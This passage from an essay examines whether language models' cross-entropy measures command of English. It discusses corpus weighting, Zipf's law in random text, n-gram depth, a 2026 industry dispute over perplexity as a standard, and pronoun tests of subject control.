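Mańczak defined language as everything people say and write, which no corpus contains. Borchmann concedes that the texts used to train models are very far from including all of this. He recommends Mańczak's "rational selection of texts", which chooses texts by their circulation and influence, and weighting corpora to reflect how people use language.

The choice of weights can change which model wins. Suppose that private messages make up 90 percent of the words people write but only 30 percent of the words they read, and that published prose makes up the rest. These are the cross-entropies of two imaginary models in bits per token:

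| | Messages | Published prose | Weighted by writing | Weighted by reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.90 | 2.30 |
| Model B | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.78 | 2.66 |

Model B is the better model of what people write, while Model A is better for what they read. Mańczak's definition seems to favour weighting by writing, because it counts what people produce, but his selection by circulation is closer to weighting by reading. Which weighting is right depends on what the model is for, so it can't be determined from the texts alone.

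Weighting by circulation also works against people whose speech rarely gets into print. In African American English, "She be working" means she works regularly, and "She working" means she is working now. A model that treated the first sentence as a mistake would predict newspapers and bestsellers almost as well as one that didn't. Yet speakers of this dialect know their grammar as well as newspaper editors know theirs, so a measure of linguistic competence shouldn't give the dialect's grammar less weight because it is printed less often.

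Reporting scores separately for each domain avoids the need for a single set of weights. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *PALOMA*, object that developers usually report perplexity on one undivided body of text, although it consists of many domains with different distributions of language. They therefore designed their benchmark without assuming that a good fit to one domain carries over to others. Separate scores better show whose English a model has learned, but they don't solve the problem of rare constructions, which are rare within each domain too.

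### Tests that random text can pass

Cross-entropy isn't the only way to compare a model with the distribution of text. One could also check whether the model's own writing follows Zipf's law, a regularity in how often words occur. If one ranks the words of a text from the most to the least frequent, the probability of the word at rank r is roughly

p(r) ∝ 1/r^α

with α close to 1. The tenth most common word is then about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. The law holds approximately for many languages, and scholars have proposed deep explanations for it, based for instance on efficient communication.

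But random typing produces nearly the same pattern. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, analyses a text made of independent random letters and spaces, an idea that goes back to the 1950s. If there are m equally likely letters and a fraction q of the keystrokes are spaces, the probability of any particular word of k letters is

q(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ / mᵏ

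With 26 letters and a space at every fifth keystroke on average, this gives:

| Letters in the word | Possible words | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.0077 |
| 2 | 676 | 0.00024 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 0.0000073 |

Each additional letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the probability of each one by 32.5. Together, these effects produce a Zipf-type law with α = log 32.5 / log 26, or about 1.07, so the general shape of the curve requires no grammar or meaning. The curve has steps because all words of the same length are equally likely, and Berman notes that real languages have a different distribution of word lengths.

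Berman concludes that Zipf-like frequencies in a model don't in themselves indicate linguistic competence. Shuffling all the words of a novel shows this more simply, because it leaves their frequencies unchanged but destroys almost every sentence. This counts against the claim that frequency is the main organizing principle of language, at least if the claim refers to the frequencies of single words.

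A better test looks at longer stretches of text. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calls a body of text "n-shallow" if an n-gram model, which sees only a short window, reproduces the statistics of longer stretches as well. A longer window then brings no improvement. English isn't shallow in this sense. Suppose that a corpus consists of these two sentences, equally often:

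```
the key to the old cabinet is
the keys to the old cabinet are
```

A model that predicts each word from the two before it will match the frequency of every three-word sequence. But after "old cabinet" it gives the two verbs equal probability, so half of the sentences it writes will have the wrong verb. Each of the two correct sentences makes up half of the corpus but only a quarter of the model's output, so the model's divergence from the corpus is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit per sentence. A model with a longer window can reduce the divergence to zero.

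One could therefore measure how much a model's predictions improve as its context window grows. An improvement would show that the model uses distant words, but not that it uses them for grammar. For example, seeing a detective's name in chapter one can help a model predict the same name in chapter nine. To measure grammatical agreement separately from this kind of repetition, one again has to choose which words to score.

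Riis is mainly concerned with what happens when models learn from text that other models wrote. If a form has frequency p, the probability that a batch of M randomly generated tokens doesn't contain it is

(1 − p)ᴹ

If a form occurs once in 100,000 tokens, a batch of 100,000 tokens will lack it 37 percent of the time. If a batch without the form replaces the old text entirely, an n-gram model trained on it can never produce the form. Rare forms therefore tend to disappear first, and a later model that minimizes cross-entropy on the new text will learn a distribution that lacks them. Riis doesn't claim that transformers behave exactly like n-gram models, and he shows that deeper structure can survive if people publish text selectively, for example by rewarding quality or novelty.

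Anyone who equates language with text has to decide whether text written by machines counts. If it does, a model could get an excellent score on a corpus in which subject control had nearly vanished, and a person who still used the construction would look like the worse speaker. Mańczak might have accepted that, since he thought that errors become norms when enough people make them, although he was thinking of human speakers.

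### The dispute over perplexity in 2026

AI companies have recently argued about whether prediction measures ability in general. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, described most of modern AI as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He published the perplexities of OpenAI's base models and proposed perplexity as a common standard for comparing developers and informing safety rules.

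Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two of Anthropic's worries, that a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could use the time to find better training methods.

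The evidence supports Kaplan's point about what the measure misses. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same cross-entropy but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found little difference between OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Ivanov studied reasoning models with public parameters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He estimated that their capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models. His estimate changed little whether he measured perplexity on computer code, web text or other training data.

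This objection matters less for grammar than for capability. Nobody attributes o3's advantage over GPT-4o to better grammar. Models seem to learn most of their English in pretraining, so two models with the same cross-entropy may well have a similar command of it and differ mainly in reasoning. The objection matters more for explaining and diagramming sentences. The reasoning model o1 drew far better syntactic trees than GPT-4 did, and a measure that covers only pretraining could miss such an improvement completely.

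Other details of the dispute are more troubling for measuring language this way. Cotra and Denain point out that OpenAI's test data came from its own codebase, and a model can become much better at predicting Python without learning anything about "promise". Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a problem that bits per byte would solve. He adds that the company admits its test set is small.

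The result also depends on which version of a model we test. A tuned model's probabilities partly reflect what its developers rewarded, so it often predicts ordinary text less well than its base model does. By Borchmann's standard, tuning could therefore make a model worse at English even if the model made fewer mistakes. Testing the base model avoids this problem when it is available, but it isn't the version people talk to.

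### A prediction about "himself" and "herself"

A claim about structure can often be turned into a prediction about the next word. For example, if the person who promises is also the understood subject of the infinitive, we should expect "herself" after "Mary promised John to behave". Theories that disagree about traces make the same prediction. Since it concerns a distribution over texts, Borchmann should accept it as linguistic.

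Lee and Schuster (2022), in *Can language models capture syntactic associations without surface cues?*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-2. They chose control because the patterns in the usual agreement tests are often visible on the surface, whereas nothing in "to behave" shows who is to behave. GPT-2 struggled with subject control, and a larger model was more accurate but still below chance.

GPT-2 scored below chance, not at chance as Millière summarizes the result. A score below chance is more informative, because a model that guessed would get about half the answers right, while one that always chose the nearest noun would get every "promise" sentence wrong. Lee and Schuster suggest that GPT-2 was doing something like this. These results are dated, since GPT-2 is from 2019 and tiny by current standards.

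Accuracy alone can be misleading in such a test, because a model may prefer "himself" everywhere just because it is more common. One can correct for this by swapping the names and comparing the model's preferences:

preference = log₂ P(herself | context) − log₂ P(himself | context)

Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Context | herself | himself | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary promised John to behave | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 bit |
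| John promised Mary to behave | 0.025 | 0.40 | −4 bits |

The model gives "himself" the higher probability both times, so its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as guessing. But making Mary the one who promises multiplies the odds of "herself" over "himself" by eight (3 bits). A model that matched the pronoun to the nearest noun would shift in the opposite direction. This model has learned something about "promise", though a strong bias toward "himself" still leads it to the wrong pronoun in the first sentence. A good report would give both the accuracy and the shift.

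Longer sentences can rule out more shortcuts. Given "After talking to John, Mary promised Bill to behave", a model that relied on the first noun or the nearest noun would predict "himself". The correct word is "herself", because Mary is the subject of "promised". In Chinese, the reflexive *ziji* can refer to someone outside its own clause, so a model can't just look for the closest subject. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) uses *ziji* as a case study.

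Newer experiments on control have mostly asked models who is to leave. In the 2026 study of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the largest model's score on subject control ranged from 50 to 96 percent depending on the format. A pronoun test would avoid this problem because the model only has to continue a sentence. It also works on base models. Repeating Lee and Schuster's experiment on current models would take few resources, and its result would be easier to interpret than most of the evidence on control so far.

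The correct answers would still have to come from people. Subject control is so rare that even a very large corpus may contain few examples that mention a man and a woman and then use a reflexive pronoun. An experimenter can instead ask English speakers to continue "Mary promised John to behave" and compare the distribution of their answers with the model's. Borchmann's condition allows experiments, so this still tests how well the model predicts what people say. He would like to test prediction before comparing the model with people, but that isn't possible here because for a construction this rare the two are the same test.
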